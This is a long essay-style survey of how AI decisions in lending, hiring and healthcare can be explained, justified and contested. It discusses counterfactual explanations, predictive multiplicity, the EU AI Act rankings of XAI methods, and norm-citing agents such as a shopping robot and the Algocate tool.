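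Philosophers commonly hold that people are responsible for an action only if they can know that they are doing it. Herbert knows that he is rejecting April, but he has no way of knowing that he is discriminating against her. Baum and colleagues conclude that he is not responsible for the discrimination, and perhaps nobody else is either. If he learned from an explanation that April's college, hobbies and postcode had weighed heavily, he might recognise that the college is historically Black and the neighbourhood mostly Black. He could then check how the system had rated similar candidates.

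Herbert also needs the system's reasons when he disagrees with it. Suppose he ranks April among the top three for her experience, her grades at Yale and her foreign language, but the system does not. The system may be biased, or it may have detected that people with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Unless Herbert can find out which, his choice between its judgment and his own will be arbitrary. Baum and colleagues say he has to know which facts the system relied on, whether it counted each for or against April, and how much weight it gave them. A counterfactual explanation may not give him this information. In one version of the story, April's mother bribed Yale to admit her, and Herbert learns that the system would have recommended April if there had been no bribe. He still cannot tell whether it treated the bribe as evidence against her character or merely as a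 reason to disregard her degree.

Justifiable AI could also help Herbert if the second model identified the risk that April would leave. But that model generates a justification for whatever the first one recommends, so it would have produced a case against April even if the first had scored her lower because of her race. Herbert would get the best argument for rejecting her, but he wouldn't know whether the system's disagreement was evidence of anything.

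It is less clear that anyone can obtain the system's own reasons. Baum and colleagues count a piece of information as a hiring model's motivating reason if it plays the right part in determining the output, and they do not assume that the model is aware of reasons. Schmidt, Baum and colleagues defend this way of talking in *The Reasons of AI Systems* on the grounds that people use AI systems because the systems work so well. For an opaque model, Baum and colleagues suggest building a surrogate model, much as LIME does, and reading the reasons from that.

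Babic and colleagues object to this method because they regard a surrogate's account of a refusal as itself a rationalisation. They also warn that people become disillusioned when they discover that an explanation was unfaithful. Baum and colleagues answer that people's accounts of their own actions are also approximations, and useful ones. That reply is fair if someone has tested how closely the surrogate matches the original, but an untested approximation gives Herbert little more protection than an invented argument.

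### Publishing the design

In *Transparency as design publicity*, Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020) try to justify decisions without recovering the reasons behind each one. They would require organisations to publish a system's goals, how its designers turned those goals into measurable quantities, and how well it performs, and to prove that they apply the same rule to everyone.

Their example is a stadium that uses face recognition to keep out terrorists. The owner would state that aim and any constraints, such as fairness. The vendor would disclose how the system balances its errors. It might, for instance, treat admitting a terrorist as no worse than excluding an innocent fan, and security experts could then object that admitting a terrorist is far worse. The vendor would also publish error rates for each race and gender and describe the test data. In the hospital's case, this policy would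 have revealed that "need" meant predicted spending. Obermeyer and colleagues needed that fact, and a hospital can disclose it even if nobody understands how the model works internally.

Loi and colleagues argue that if the goals and trade-offs are justified and the organisation applies the rule consistently, every resulting decision is justified, including the mistaken ones. They adapt this from Rawls, who held that the shares people receive under just institutions are themselves just. Someone who was refused a loan but would have repaid it cannot demand an exception, because the system would no longer serve its purpose if everyone received one. Granting an exception to one person would be favouritism, as when a hospital allocates scarce treatment by lottery but exempts the head physician's son from the draw.

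Muralidharan and Savulescu think people are entitled to more than evidence that a decision-maker predicts accurately. At a parole hearing, for example, showing that a psychiatrist is very good at predicting reoffending isn't enough. A prisoner who is denied parole will want to know how it could be true that they are still dangerous.

Design publicity has its own faithfulness requirement, which applies to the policy rather than to each decision. Loi and colleagues say that the organisation should publish the goals for which it really deployed the system. An auditor can at least compare a published target with the one in the training code, but establishing what produced one output of a large neural network is much harder.

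### A respectable argument for a forbidden decision

Muralidharan and Savulescu describe a case that seems to count against their view. Sam, a Black man with a credit score of 680, applies for a loan. The first model is racially biased and recommends refusal. The second model generates a justification for this, which is that Sam's score is below 720 and his income is too low. The bank typically refuses similar white applicants only at a score of around 660. Either cut-off would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone, so a banker who reads one argument at a time sees nothing wrong.

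They agree that this is unjust, but propose regularly auditing the justifications instead of inspecting the model. They even argue that a biased model need not make a bank's procedure unfair. Suppose the second model always cites a cut-off of 700, while the first actually uses 710 for Indian applicants, but no Indian applicant scores between 700 and 710. The banker then makes the same decisions, for the same reasons, as one who applies the 700 rule without AI. If the biased model recommended refusing an Indian applicant with a score of 705, the banker could see that this broke the rule and reject the recommendation.

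This is convincing if the banker actually applies the rule. But Dell'Acqua's recruiters put in less effort when they had a more accurate system, and a banker who behaved like them would in effect be applying the model's rule. Audits of the justifications would also be less effective than Sam's case suggests. His bank cites a single number, which makes the contradiction easy to find. A more fluent model could give a short job history as the reason for refusing one Black applicant and high debts for the next. Since no two applicants are alike, the letters need not contradict each other. An auditor would have to compare refusal rates among similar applicants, or change the race on an application and run the model again, neither of which requires the letters.

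Sam's case also shows a limit to the argument that bad decisions need bad arguments. The second model's argument against him contains no false statements or invalid steps. When norms allow a range of decisions, a model can defend any of them, and prejudice can determine which one each person gets.

Evidence about how a decision was produced can also mislead. Loi and colleagues note that a counterfactual explanation may miss discrimination that works through postcodes. It may also show that race changed a decision even though the designers included race to equalise error rates between groups. Muralidharan and Savulescu add that a model that predicts repayment equally well for every race may still use race, because past injustice affects people's finances in ways that other data do not capture. An auditor therefore has to know whether a criterion was used, why it was used, and what effects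 it had.

The mechanism can still matter. For Muralidharan and Savulescu, whether a decision is right depends on how the world is and what evidence the decider has. That suits Dave's treatment, where the aim is to serve his interests and values. But a rule against racial discrimination is partly about the reasons people act on. Whether the bank complied with it depends on what part race played in the refusal, so the bank cannot justify the refusal without a true account of the part race played.

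Likewise, a lottery can justify a decision only if it actually produced that decision. Babic and colleagues imagine a waiting list of 100 people who need kidneys. The first 50 places go to white patients aged 51 to 60 in poor health, and the rest go to Black patients aged 21 to 30 in good health. The ranking looks indefensible, but Babic and colleagues allow that someone might defend it if coin tosses had determined the order.

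### When a wrong answer comes with a good argument

An AI system's argument can give users good reason to reject a more reliable system's answer. Muralidharan and Savulescu consider system A, which is right 99% of the time and gives no reasons, and system B, which is right 80% of the time and argues for its answers. A critic of Justifiable AI could say that only a system's reliability justifies its decisions and that the argument adds nothing. The critic would therefore always follow A when the two disagree. Muralidharan and Savulescu reply that B's argument may identify a fact which shows that A is wrong in this case. Similarly, a doctor who discovers that a blood sample came from another patient should ignore the result, however reliable the test.

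But B's arguments have to be very good. Suppose each question has two possible answers and the systems make their mistakes independently. A is right and B wrong in 0.99 × 0.20 = 19.8% of cases, and B is right and A wrong in 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.8%, so A is right in about 96% of their disagreements. If readers side with B whenever its argument convinces them, they will do better than by always following A only if they are convinced more than about 25 times as often when B is right as when it is wrong. Even if they were convinced every time B was right, they could be convinced no more than about 4% of the time when it was wrong.

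That leads to the objection that people are not such good judges, and that a fluent argument may persuade them to accept a mistake. Muralidharan and Savulescu have three replies. The first is that whether an argument justifies a decision does not depend on whether people can recognise that it does. This is true of what a justification is, but it does not make the system any safer to use.

Their second reply is that designers can make a system reliable as well as justifiable, so that it has fewer mistakes to defend. This is also true, and it is a good reason not to accept B's 80% in exchange for its arguments. But greater reliability does not make the remaining bad arguments easier to detect, and people who have read many sound ones may become less careful.

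The third reply is that people find mistakes in other people's reasoning more easily than they produce sound reasoning, which is why scholars use peer review. A second model could show users what they had missed and give them a chance to catch its errors. This is their best practical reply, but whether it works depends on what the reader knows. Dave knows whether he cares about food, but Sam cannot check a claim about how often people with his credit score default, and he has never seen the letters other applicants received. Experiments are needed to establish how often readers catch such errors.

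Savulescu also co-wrote *Justifiability and AI*, which is more cautious about this use of a second model. Babic and colleagues doubt that machines can settle conflicts between values, and say that people generally should not automate justifications. They warn that justifications can serve only to placate the people who receive them. They also suggest that having to justify a decision can improve it by making the decision-maker stop and think. Justifiable AI could weaken that benefit. A banker who has to write the case for refusing Sam may find that there isn't one, but the second model will supply an argument whether or not the refusal is right.

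## What a technical explanation can prove about a decision

A faithful explanation avoids invented reasons, but someone still has to judge whether the rule it reveals is a good one. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, argue that people usually do this by comparing the rule with their own sense of what is relevant. In one of their examples, the computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a model for predicting complications from pneumonia associated asthma with a lower risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because patients with asthma monitor their breathing, go to hospital earlier and are treated sooner there. But anyone who knows a little about the two diseases can see that asthma does not protect people from pneumonia.

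Selbst and Barocas then imagine that the model had relied on a diagnosis of skin cancer instead. Doctors could not dismiss that as an obvious mistake, but they could not explain it medically either. Selbst and Barocas call a model *inscrutable* if it is too complicated for a person to work out which outputs follow from which inputs, and *nonintuitive* if people can see the relationship it relies on but cannot think why that relationship would hold. Explanation methods can make a model less inscrutable, but even a perfectly clear model may be nonintuitive.

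People also too easily invent stories to explain what a model does. Researchers who applied LIME to a model that tells wolves from huskies found that it relied on snow in the background. Selbst and Barocas admit that while writing their article they disagreed about which animal the photographs had shown in snow, and that a story about huskies living in snowy places would have been just as convincing as one about wolves. In another case, a company found that employees who had installed their own web browser stayed longer in their jobs. An executive suggested that such people make informed choices, which may or may not be true.

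The legal scholar Pauline Kim would forbid employers to rely on a pattern in a model if it disadvantages a protected group and nobody can sensibly explain it. Engineers who inspect the model for obvious errors would probably leave the pattern in. Selbst and Barocas point out that both approaches are default rules for cases that intuition cannot settle.

An account of the inputs also covers only part of what an applicant may want to know. Kasirzadeh (2019), in *Mathematical Decisions & Non-causal Elements of Explainable AI*, imagines Nora, a competent applicant whom an algorithm rejects for a job. Nora could ask which inputs caused the rejection and which merely correlated with it. She could also ask what statistical assumptions and objectives shaped the model, what part the training data played, and which of her qualities the company had turned into numbers. Most explanation methods address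 only the questions about causes and correlations.

### What counts as a wrong decision

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) defines a wrong decision before examining what explanations can prove. For a loan, let Y be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not, let x be the applicant's true data, and let τ be the chance of repayment that the bank requires.

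- The *normatively correct* decision matches the true outcome. The bank approves the applicant if Y = 1 and refuses if Y = 0.
- The *epistemically correct* decision is the one that the applicant's data warrant. The bank approves if p(x) > τ, where p(x) is the true probability that someone with data x would repay.
- The *actual* decision follows the same rule with the bank's estimate. The bank approves if p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is its model and x̃ is the data in its file, which may contain errors.

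"Normatively" refers here to the bank's own aim of lending to people who will repay, not to the norms of society. Suppose the bank requires a 70% chance of repayment, and 60% of people with the same data as an applicant would repay. Refusing this applicant is epistemically correct. If the applicant would have repaid, the refusal is still normatively incorrect, though the bank will probably never find out.

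### Errors somewhere nearby

Freiesleben and colleagues pair three explanation methods with widely held rules of thumb. They assume the rule of thumb is correct in the case at hand, then work out what follows if the explanation conflicts with it.

Under the continuity rule for counterfactual explanations, applicants with nearly identical data should get the same decision. If a counterfactual shows that the model would approve an applicant nearly identical to one it refused, one of the two decisions must be wrong, but the mistake could be the approval.

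For example, suppose a model has a single input x, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true chance of repayment equals x. The bank requires a chance above 0.5, so it should approve only applicants with x above 0.5. Its model wrongly estimates the chance as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise, so the bank approves applicants with x between 0.25 and 0.75.

An applicant with x = 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4 and is refused. The refusal is correct, because the true chance is only 0.2. The nearest counterfactual lies just above x = 0.25. Someone with x = 0.26 would get an estimate of 0.52 and be approved, although the true chance is 0.26. The applicant has found a real error, but it is the approval at x = 0.26, and if the bank corrected it, both would be refused.

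For LIME, the rule is monotonicity. A higher income, for example, should not reduce an applicant's chance of repaying if everything else stays the same. If LIME gives income a negative weight and its formula fits the model closely enough, the model must be estimating some probability wrongly near this applicant. The fit is close enough if LIME varies the inputs independently and the formula's average squared error is smaller than the variance that income alone contributes to the formula's output.

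This finding is even weaker, because a wrong estimate doesn't always lead to a wrong decision. In the example with one input, an applicant at x = 0.6 gets an estimate of 0.8, and the estimate falls as x rises, when it should rise. Yet the model correctly approves everyone with x between 0.5 and 0.7.

*Anchors* searches for a short rule that is enough to determine the model's decision in nearly all similar cases. It might find that the model refuses applicants with two recent defaults almost regardless of their other data. People might have a rule of thumb that large savings are enough to justify a loan. Suppose the Anchors rule holds in 95% of the similar cases it covers, and more than 5% of all similar cases involve both two defaults and large savings. Then the model must be refusing at least one applicant who, by that rule of thumb, ought to get a loan.

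Freiesleben and colleagues show that the decision about an applicant may still be correct, using the example of a person to whom the rule of thumb does not apply. An applicant who does have large savings has a stronger case. If large savings are sufficient for approval, refusing this applicant was wrong. But that follows from the rule of thumb and the refusal alone, so the explanation adds nothing to the proof. Establishing that large savings are sufficient is the hard part, since heavy debts might outweigh them.

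Freiesleben and colleagues also trained models on the records of 1,000 German credit applicants, 700 of whom were good risks. One model refused an applicant who had asked for 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. This conflicts with both continuity and monotonicity, and LIME confirmed that asking for more improved the applicant's chances. Most people would rightly conclude that something was wrong with the model. Its decisions were correct for 68% of test cases, whereas approving everyone would have been correct for 70%. The inconsistency is a good reason to examine the model, but it is not enough to reverse the refusal, because it does not show that the applicant would have repaid 1,344. The bank could also remove the inconsistency by refusing the larger request.

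### Evidence that can overturn a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that bear on the decision about an individual applicant: disagreement between equally good models, errors in the applicant's data, and relevant facts the model did not use.

Disagreement of this kind is called *predictive multiplicity*. A bank can train many models on the same records, changing only details such as the random numbers used at the start, and get models that are about equally accurate but reach different decisions about some applicants. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, stress that this is not necessarily the developer's fault. As long as a model makes some mistakes, another model can make the same number of mistakes about different people.

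Suppose a bank trains 100 equally good models, and 60 of them reject a certain applicant while 40 approve. Only one of those decisions can be epistemically correct, so at least 40 of the models are wrong about this person. In general, the probability that a randomly chosen model is wrong is at least the smaller of the two shares. The bank has to choose the models without regard to the applicant's data, because otherwise it could assemble a set whose outputs match its decision.

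This result concerns the random choice of a model, not the refusal that the applicant received, so it is weaker than it may sound. If the refusal was correct, the 40 models that would have approved the loan are wrong. If 90 models approve the applicant but the bank uses one of the 10 that refuse, the guaranteed minimum is only 10%, even though the applicant has a much stronger complaint than when 40 approve. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that a bank with no reason to prefer its own model cannot defend a decision well when the other models contradict it. That seems right, but when the models are evenly split, approving the loan would be just as hard to defend. Close disagreement is a better reason for a person to review the application afresh than for the bank to approve it automatically.

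Freiesleben and colleagues would tell applicants how much the models disagree about them. Frohnapfel and colleagues propose that developers give this information to deployers, who could decide whether the output for a given person is reliable enough to use. Either approach would benefit some people more than others. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites research by Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, who found that disagreement is especially large near the threshold and disproportionately affects members of minority groups.

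Equally good models can all make the same mistake, so their agreement does not prove that a decision is right. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, tested a way to catch more of these mistakes. Their system combines several models, checks how much each prediction varies when the input changes slightly, and sends doubtful cases to a human expert. Far fewer wrong predictions escaped review than when they audited a single model, and the experts had only moderately more cases to check. The system still cannot detect a mistake that all the models make confidently, as they might if past loan officers had recorded the same false information about many borrowers.

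An applicant can get a decision reversed more directly by showing that it relied on wrong data. For example, a bank might attach a court judgment to the file of an applicant who only shares the debtor's name. If the applicant proves the mistake and the model approves the loan once the judgment is removed, the refusal was epistemically incorrect, according to Freiesleben and colleagues. Their proof assumes that the model decides correctly when it has the right data. The bank can hardly dispute that assumption after relying on the model to refuse the loan. Applicants therefore need to see their data and be able to run the model on corrected values.

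A counterfactual explanation may reveal such an error, but only by luck. Huang and Grote describe Aisha, whose mortgage application fails because the bank has miscalculated her debt-to-income ratio. If the bank tells her that a ratio below a certain figure would have been acceptable, she can work out that hers is already lower. But the bank might tell her about a different input, such as her savings, and she would learn nothing about the mistake. The bank could more easily ask her to check her record.

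Evidence can also overturn a decision if it concerns something the model had no data on. Suppose a bank requires a repayment probability above 50%, and only 40% of applicants with a certain set of recorded data would repay. Of these applicants, 70% of those who have just signed a permanent employment contract would repay, but the model has no input for contracts. An applicant in this group who produces such a contract should get the loan under the bank's own rule, even though the model was right about the recorded data.

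Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a proof that a bank with perfect knowledge of the probabilities will, on average, make no more normatively incorrect decisions if it considers additional facts. The proof is sound when the bank requires a 50% chance of repayment, but not for every threshold. Suppose the bank requires an 80% chance, and each of 100 applicants appears to have an 85% chance. It approves them all and makes about 15 mistakes. If it then learns that half of them have a 95% chance and half have a 75% chance, it refuses the second half and makes about 40 mistakes, mostly by refusing people who would have repaid.

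The bank may still prefer this result. An 80% threshold makes sense if a default costs the bank four times as much as turning away a good borrower. If each good borrower turned away counts as 1 and each default as 4, the total cost falls from 60 to 47.5. Additional facts therefore serve the bank's aims but can increase the number of people it misjudges.

In practice, a bank will rarely know how much a new contract raises the chance of repayment, so the applicant has to argue the point. A counterfactual can help here. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue for Yaojun, with the explanation that the risk would have been lower if he were not vegan. The pattern makes sense because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron, so the usual reason for the pattern does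 not apply to him. The explanation indicates which neglected fact matters, if he knows enough medicine to see the connection.

### The bank's own principles

A bank can pass all of these tests and still treat people badly, because Freiesleben and colleagues measure its decisions against the principles it has adopted. If the bank sets a needlessly high threshold, refusing people who fall below it is epistemically correct. If past discrimination has left members of one group less able to repay, decisions based on a model that accurately predicts this are also epistemically correct. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that people can contest such decisions on ethical grounds, but don't examine those grounds.

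They start from the bank's principles for practical reasons. Most disputes never reach a court, and a bank will find it hard to reject an argument based on its own commitments. Using the bank's principles is also easier than specifying every relevant norm in formal logic, which they say Algocate, an earlier system for contesting decisions, requires. But their approach works best when the bank wants to find its mistakes, and they admit that many organisations have interests opposed to those of the people being assessed.

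Selbst and Barocas give an example in which the principles themselves are at fault. A predatory lender could use an accurate model of loan default to find people in poorly served communities and charge them more than their risk warrants, because they have few other places to borrow. Correcting the data or comparing models would not reveal the wrong, and people can condemn the practice without knowing anything about the model.

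Like Loi and colleagues, Selbst and Barocas therefore want organisations to document a system's goals and trade-offs. They also want lenders to record the alternatives they rejected, such as paying for data about people with short credit histories, and how their staff use the scores. For example, one lender might automatically refuse anyone with a predicted risk of default above 50%, while a credit union might have a loan officer review everyone between 40% and 60%. The organisation could publish these records in an impact assessment or keep them for disclosure in a lawsuit. An applicant or regulator could use them to identify which policy to dispute, but not to show that a refusal was wrong.

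### Counterfactuals that support a complaint

A counterfactual can sometimes reveal a breach of a norm that the organisation did not choose. Huang and Grote describe Kenji, a job applicant who would have got the job with one more year of experience and would also have got it if he were white. Knowing about the experience could help him succeed next time, but knowing about race gives him grounds to demand a review of this decision, even if the extra year is the smaller change by whatever measure the employer uses.

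Their general rule is that a counterfactual supports contesting a decision when it changes a feature that the relevant laws or norms forbid the decision-maker to use, and when the result depends on that feature robustly enough to warrant a review. Freiesleben and colleagues ask for more, evidence that would justify reversing the decision, and they also address a different question. A counterfactual about Kenji's race suggests that the employer treated him in a way that the law forbids, but it does not show that he would have been a good employee.

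A counterfactual that supports recourse can rarely do this, because people cannot easily change most of the features that employers and lenders are not allowed to use, such as race, sex and age. A program designed to give useful advice will therefore tend to leave out the counterfactuals Kenji needs. An employer who wants to avoid complaints could also exploit this by telling him only about the year of experience.

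Checking each forbidden feature separately can miss discrimination based on a combination of features. A model might reject a woman of colour, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if she were a white man. With three two-valued forbidden features, there are seven combinations to check, and with five there are 31.

Other counterfactuals support a complaint only when the applicant has further evidence. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for low-skilled service jobs and was turned down after taking personality tests. Knowing that a better test score would have got him an interview would not have been enough to support a complaint. He also needed to show that his disorder had lowered the score and that it was irrelevant to the work. His reports from earlier jobs could help show this. The same counterfactual would be much less useful to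 an applicant without such reports.

Since organisations cannot predict which counterfactual each person will need, Huang and Grote would let people put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with help from a caseworker. The limit is needed because someone with unlimited questions might reconstruct the model or infer private information about others. Caseworkers would also cost money, and Huang and Grote leave open how much society should be willing to pay. But their proposal would prevent the organisation from choosing which facts the applicant hears, and would let people like Aisha test corrected data.

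### Ranking methods against the AI Act

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, ranked ten widely used explanation methods by how well they fit the Act's requirements. For the Act's right to an explanation of individual decisions, they considered three properties. Faithfulness means that an explanation includes the inputs that influenced the output and no others. Robustness means mainly that similar cases get similar explanations, though it also includes resistance to deliberate manipulation, which counts half as much. Simplicity means that the explanation mentions few inputs.

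They scored each method from 1 to 5 on these points, divided the scores by 5 and averaged the three properties. The table gives the results for five methods, calculated from the published scores. RuleSHAP uses SHAP to build a set of if-then rules, and DiCE generates counterfactual explanations.

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Simplicity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
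| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Sovrano and colleagues caution that a high score does not prove legal compliance, and that the scores are meaningful only for comparing the methods they assessed. ChatGPT proposed the initial scores, and the researchers revised all of them after reviewing the literature. The order of the methods stayed the same when the researchers changed the weights of the legal requirements by up to 0.2 in either direction. But this check did not test the scores themselves, which rest on expert judgment.

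Averaging also allows a strength to offset a serious weakness. Anchors ranks second because its rules are short, even though its stability score is the lowest possible. A bank that ran it twice on the same refusal could give the applicant two different "sufficient" reasons. The Act's explanations are meant to help people exercise their rights, including by contesting decisions, and an applicant who received both reasons would not know which to dispute.

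The ranking also doesn't measure whether an explanation can reveal a wrong decision, so SHAP's first place doesn't guarantee that it would help an applicant prove an error. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that a counterfactual version of SHAP cannot reliably detect even a wrong estimate for people similar to the applicant, because it relies heavily on the model's outputs for very different people.

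In *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, Babic and Cohen (2023) reject after-the-fact explanations of opaque models as "fool's gold". They recommend considering models that people can read directly, even though these are sometimes less accurate. In the German credit example, the readable model, a decision tree with at most three levels, was right 73% of the time, compared with 68% for the much deeper tree that penalised the smaller request. This does not show that readable models are generally as accurate, because the result comes from a single small dataset and Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately let the deep tree fit its training data too closely.

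The small tree refused applicants in certain checking-account categories if they wanted to borrow for more than 31.5 months. An applicant could read that rule without LIME or SHAP, and would not have to wonder whether it matched how the model decided. The bank would still have to explain why a long loan should count so heavily against someone. The rule also refused at least one applicant who was a good risk.

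## Systems designed to cite the norms they follow

The small decision tree in the German credit example shows applicants the rule the bank applied, but that rule is only a pattern in repayment data. Some researchers have instead tried to build systems whose working rules are laws, customs or moral rules. An account of how such a system decided would also name the norms that support the decision.

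### The driver who breaks the law

Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, set this goal for software agents such as self-driving cars, and defined three abilities:

- *Explainable agency*: the system can give the reasons for its activities when someone asks.
- *Normative agency*: the system follows the norms of its society as far as possible.
- *Justified agency*: the system follows those norms and explains its activities in terms of them.

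Langley hypothesizes that any system with explainable and normative agency will also have justified agency, because engineers can store a norm in much the same form as a goal. An agent that can explain that it chose a route because it was short could then also explain that it took a detour to avoid crossing a neighbour's lawn.

An agent that follows norms and can explain its decisions may still not cite those norms in its explanations. For example, a car might stop at red lights because its makers trained it to, yet explain its trips only in terms of time and fuel. Langley therefore proposes an experiment in which researchers would add explanations to one version of an agent and norms to another, combine the two, and test whether the combined agent could justify itself acceptably in a driving simulator.

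Langley also rules out post-hoc rationalisation. The agent has to compare alternatives, record why it preferred one, and retrieve that record when someone asks. Langley concludes that opaque policies learned from large training sets cannot meet this standard.

The main example is a driver taking a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital. The driver speeds, weaves through traffic, runs red lights and drives on the pavement, but takes care not to hit anyone. Afterwards the driver explains that the friend's life seemed to be in danger, and that this mattered more than politeness or traffic law.

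Langley suggests that an agent could weigh conflicting norms numerically, but gives no numbers. The weights below are invented for illustration, on the assumption that the friend would die if the driver obeyed every traffic rule.

| Norm | Cost of breaking it | Lawful plan | Fast plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not hit anyone | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Save a passenger whose life is in danger | 100 | 100 | 0 |
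| Keep off the pavement | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Stop at red lights | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Obey the speed limit | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Do not cut in front of others | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **50** |

The driver can justify the fast plan from the table. The driver broke four norms with a combined weight of 50 because keeping them would have meant breaking one with a weight of 100. If the delay had carried only a one-in-three risk of death, the expected weight of norms broken under the lawful plan would have been about 33, and the driver should have obeyed the law.

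The result also depends on which plans the agent considers. If the driver could have arrived in time without using the pavement, that plan would have had a penalty of 30, and nothing would justify driving on the pavement. Someone who cares more about pedestrians might give the pavement rule a weight of 80, which would raise the fast plan's penalty to 110 and lead that person to condemn it. The two judgments differ because of the weight given to the pavement rule, and the calculation can't establish which weight is right.

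### A shopping robot that answers "why?"

In *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019) built an agent to meet Langley's definition of justified agency. They wrote its norms in a form of *temporal logic*, which extends ordinary logic with operators for time, such as G ("always") and F ("eventually"). These operators let a norm cover a whole sequence of actions.

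In their example, a simulated robot goes shopping for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch, but it can afford only one of them. It has two rules, which apply to each object *o*:

- G ¬(leave ∧ holding(*o*) ∧ ¬bought(*o*)): never leave the shop holding something you have not bought.
- F (leave ∧ holding(*o*)): leave the shop holding the object.

The robot counts how many objects violate each rule. Each rule also has a priority and a weight. The robot can trade off rules of equal priority by weight, as in the driver's table, but no gain on a lower-priority rule can make up for breaking a higher one. The rule against stealing has the higher priority here. Its main options compare as follows:

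| Plan | Objects stolen | Objects not brought home |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the glasses | 0 | 1 |
| Buy the watch | 0 | 1 |
| Buy the watch and steal the glasses | 1 | 0 |
| Steal both | 2 | 0 |
| Leave with nothing | 0 | 2 |

The robot first rejects every plan that involves stealing, and then chooses one that leaves only one object behind. It buys the glasses.

The robot can list its rules, its actions and the rules it broke. When someone asks why something happened, the robot first checks whether it did. For example, if asked why it bought nothing, it replies that it bought the glasses. If the event did happen, the robot looks for a different sequence of actions that would have avoided it. If there is none, as when someone asks why it didn't buy everything, it says that the alternative was impossible. Otherwise, it compares the rule violations in that sequence with those in the sequence it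 followed.

If someone asks the robot why it did not leave with both objects, it says that it could have, but that doing so would have broken more important rules. When questioned further, it describes buying the watch and walking out with the unpaid glasses, and says that this would have been worse than leaving the watch behind. When asked why it bought the glasses, it says that buying the watch instead would not have broken a more important rule. This answer is an advantage over Muralidharan and Savulescu's second model, which would produce an argument for the glasses even though the norms do not favour them.

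The robot's answers give its actual reasons because it uses the same rules to choose its actions and to explain them. But Kasenberg and colleagues' method works only if every action has a predictable result, the robot has found the best plan, and another program has translated the user's question into logic. Their own program can turn only fairly simple rules into English.

They tested the answers on 89 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person read five dialogues with the robot. One group read the full answers. Another read vague statements written by the researchers, such as that the alternative would have broken more important rules. A third read answers with the full content but in clumsy, literal translations of the formulas.

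Participants rated three statements on a five-point scale: that they understood what the robot was trying to communicate, that they understood how it made decisions, and that they trusted its ability to obey norms in a principled way. The full answers scored significantly higher than both alternatives on the two statements about understanding (p ≤ .001 in each comparison). On trust, they scored significantly higher than the literal translations (p = .004), but their advantage over the vague statements was not significant (p = .060).

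When the robot named the rules and described the alternative, people felt that they understood it better, but they may not have trusted it more than when it gave a bare assurance. Kasenberg and colleagues nevertheless say that the study confirmed their hypothesis about trust. The study did not test whether people's understanding was correct, for example by asking them to predict what the robot would do in another shop.

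It also did not test Langley's hypothesis, since nobody built the two abilities separately and then combined them. The robot does show that one set of rules can both guide an agent's choices and supply its justifications, at least in a shop with two items.

### Challenging a decision by citing a norm

Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer designed Algocate, a tool for people who want to contest an algorithmic decision. They hold that a justification must refer to a standard outside the system, such as a legal or ethical norm. To challenge a decision, a person cites a norm it seems to violate, and the tool produces evidence for and against the decision.

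Tajouri and colleagues illustrate the approach with their dialogue about the 45% debt limit and the applicant's new job. To settle that dispute by itself, a program would need formal statements of the debt limit and of when a new job matters, and a ruling on which argument is stronger.

Freiesleben and colleagues find the basic idea sound but impractical, because Algocate needs a complete logical specification of the norms and an ordering of arguments by strength. If the bank leaves out the norm about new jobs, no norm in the system supports the applicant's complaint, however reasonable it is.

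*Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) describes why such specifications take so much work. Statutes often use general words and sometimes contradict each other, and rules are hard to extract from judges' reasoning in past cases. New cases may also involve factors that no existing rule mentions.

A further problem is that the outcome can depend on how the arguments are ranked, as one of Prajescu and Confalonieri's examples shows. A customer sues a bank for a refund, saying that a hacker made a payment from the account. The bank says that the customer carelessly shared the login details. Prajescu and Confalonieri assign a value to each argument, and an attack fails if the argument it targets serves a more important value. They rank customer protection first and the customer's duty of care last, so the refund claim survives every attack from the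 bank. If the court instead ranked the duty of care first, the bank's claim of carelessness would defeat the refund claim.

In both versions, the ranking determines the outcome before anyone has established whether there was a hacker. Prajescu and Confalonieri acknowledge that the favoured party is clear from the start, and suggest that the bank could still win by proving gross negligence or fraud. But the model doesn't include that exception until somebody adds it. The system can state its reasons clearly, but most of the judgment lies in the ranking, which the losing party will want to dispute.

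*Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alternative, a formal dialogue in which the parties introduce norms and facts only as they need them. The organisation begins by asserting its decision, and has to give a reason when the applicant denies that the decision is right. It might say that the applicant is over 18 and therefore cannot have a youth loan. The applicant could reply that the rule makes an exception for unemployed people under 25, and the organisation could answer with an identity card showing that the applicant is 26.

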